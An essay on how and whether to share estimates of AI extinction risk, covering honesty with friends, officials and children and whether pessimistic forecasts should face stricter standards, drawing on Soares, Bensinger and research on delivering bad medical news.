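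A speaker with a grim view has good reason to answer truthfully when someone asks for it, because people may want to know it when deciding how to spend their time. It is less clear that he should volunteer it, since he may be wrong and discourage someone whose work would have helped. But he should speak up if he advises a government or a charity, because they rely on him to say when he thinks a plan is useless.

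### Hope beyond the evidence

Kind people are often tempted to offer more hope than they have. When Mr. J. begs his doctor not to give up on him, she at first responds by mentioning an experimental treatment, although she knows that patients like him rarely benefit from a third round of chemotherapy. The researcher would be doing the same if she told her friend, "I'm sure they'll work something out." If he then thought the risk was already 10%, he would have less reason to support the agreement that she thinks could bring it down to 10%.

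Some people who fear extinction talk about job losses or AI-assisted terrorism instead, because those subjects sound less alarming. Soares, in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, considers this dishonest, and thinks listeners notice when someone argues from a concern that isn't their main one. He adds that solutions to these other problems mostly wouldn't prevent superintelligence. He also thinks the caution is unnecessary. At one dinner where guests raised AI-assisted terrorism, an elected official replied that he was more worried about self-improving AI wiping out humanity, perhaps within three years. Officials who go to such dinners are probably more receptive than most, so this is weak evidence that bluntness works in general, but the objection to dishonesty doesn't depend on whether bluntness works.

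The researcher can offer hope without changing her number. Soares likes to point out that countries banned the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and the layer then healed. This shows that governments can cooperate against a global danger. It is much weaker evidence that they will do so on AI, where companies and countries expect far greater gains from carrying on. If she uses the example, she should still tell her friend that she puts the chance of an agreement at only one in five.

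Children need more care, because they can do very little about the danger and may take an adult's distress as proof of it. It helps to ask what prompted the question, since a nine-year-old who wants to know whether AI will kill everyone may have heard something frightening at school or noticed that her parents seem worried. Her mother could say, "Some people who study it think it could happen. Lots of grown-ups are working to stop it, and it isn't your job." All of that is true even if the mother's estimate is 50%, and leaving out the figure doesn't deceive a child who couldn't do much with it. "No, of course not" would be a lie, and the girl might be less willing to ask again once she found out.

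There is more reason to share the figures, and the conditions they depend on, with a sixteen-year-old who is choosing what to study, since they could affect the choice. But if a teenager is already too frightened to sleep, or talks about not wanting to live, the estimate can wait until they have had help. The experiments on messages about AI were done with adults, so all of this advice rests on judgment.

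### Should high estimates meet a stricter standard?

In the debate that followed "Death with Dignity", Bensinger objected to holding high risk estimates to a stricter standard than low ones. He wrote that both are factual claims about the world, so an ideal reasoner would be about as wary of apparent optimists as of apparent pessimists. He worried that special rules for alarming views would make people censor themselves.

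Speakers who withheld grim estimates would distort what everyone else believes about the risk. If five researchers put the risk at 10% and five put it at 80%, their average is 45%. If four of the researchers at 80% keep quiet, the average among those who speak falls to about 22%, although nobody has changed their mind.

The reader Bensinger was answering denied wanting a stricter standard, and said people were confused because Yudkowsky had expressed an extreme view without explaining how he reached it. That complaint is fair, and it would be equally fair against someone who put the risk at one in a million without explanation.

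A better argument for treating high estimates differently is that they can hurt people. One reader blamed "Death with Dignity" for months of poor mental health, which a cheerful forecast seems unlikely to cause. But a low estimate can also do harm if it is wrong, by reassuring people who then oppose precautions that might have saved them. This harm is easy to overlook because those people don't complain to the forecaster.

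Doctors once made a similar argument for silence. Baile and colleagues recall that in the 1950s and 1960s, most physicians thought it inhumane to tell patients they had cancer. But in a survey of 1,251 Americans published in 1982, 96% said they would want to know, and 85% would want a realistic estimate of how long they had to live if the outlook was grave. Baile and colleagues found no good support for the idea that bad news always does psychological harm. It does harm some people, so they wrote a method for delivering it gently rather than recommending that doctors hide it.

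The same approach would work for AI. Bensinger is right that a high estimate shouldn't need more evidence than a low one, and the objection from harm is a good reason to take more care over how and when to state it. But that care can become a stricter standard if only pessimists have to provide conditions, context and a plan every time they speak.

Optimists should therefore give their conditions too. Suppose an economist puts the risk at 3% because he is 95% sure that governments will regulate AI well. He thinks the risk would be 1% with good regulation and 41% without it:

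0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 41% = 3%

His low figure leaves out a 40-point difference, nearly as large as the one the researcher's 50% leaves out. If he tells a senator only that the risk is 3%, she may vote against the regulation that his estimate depends on.
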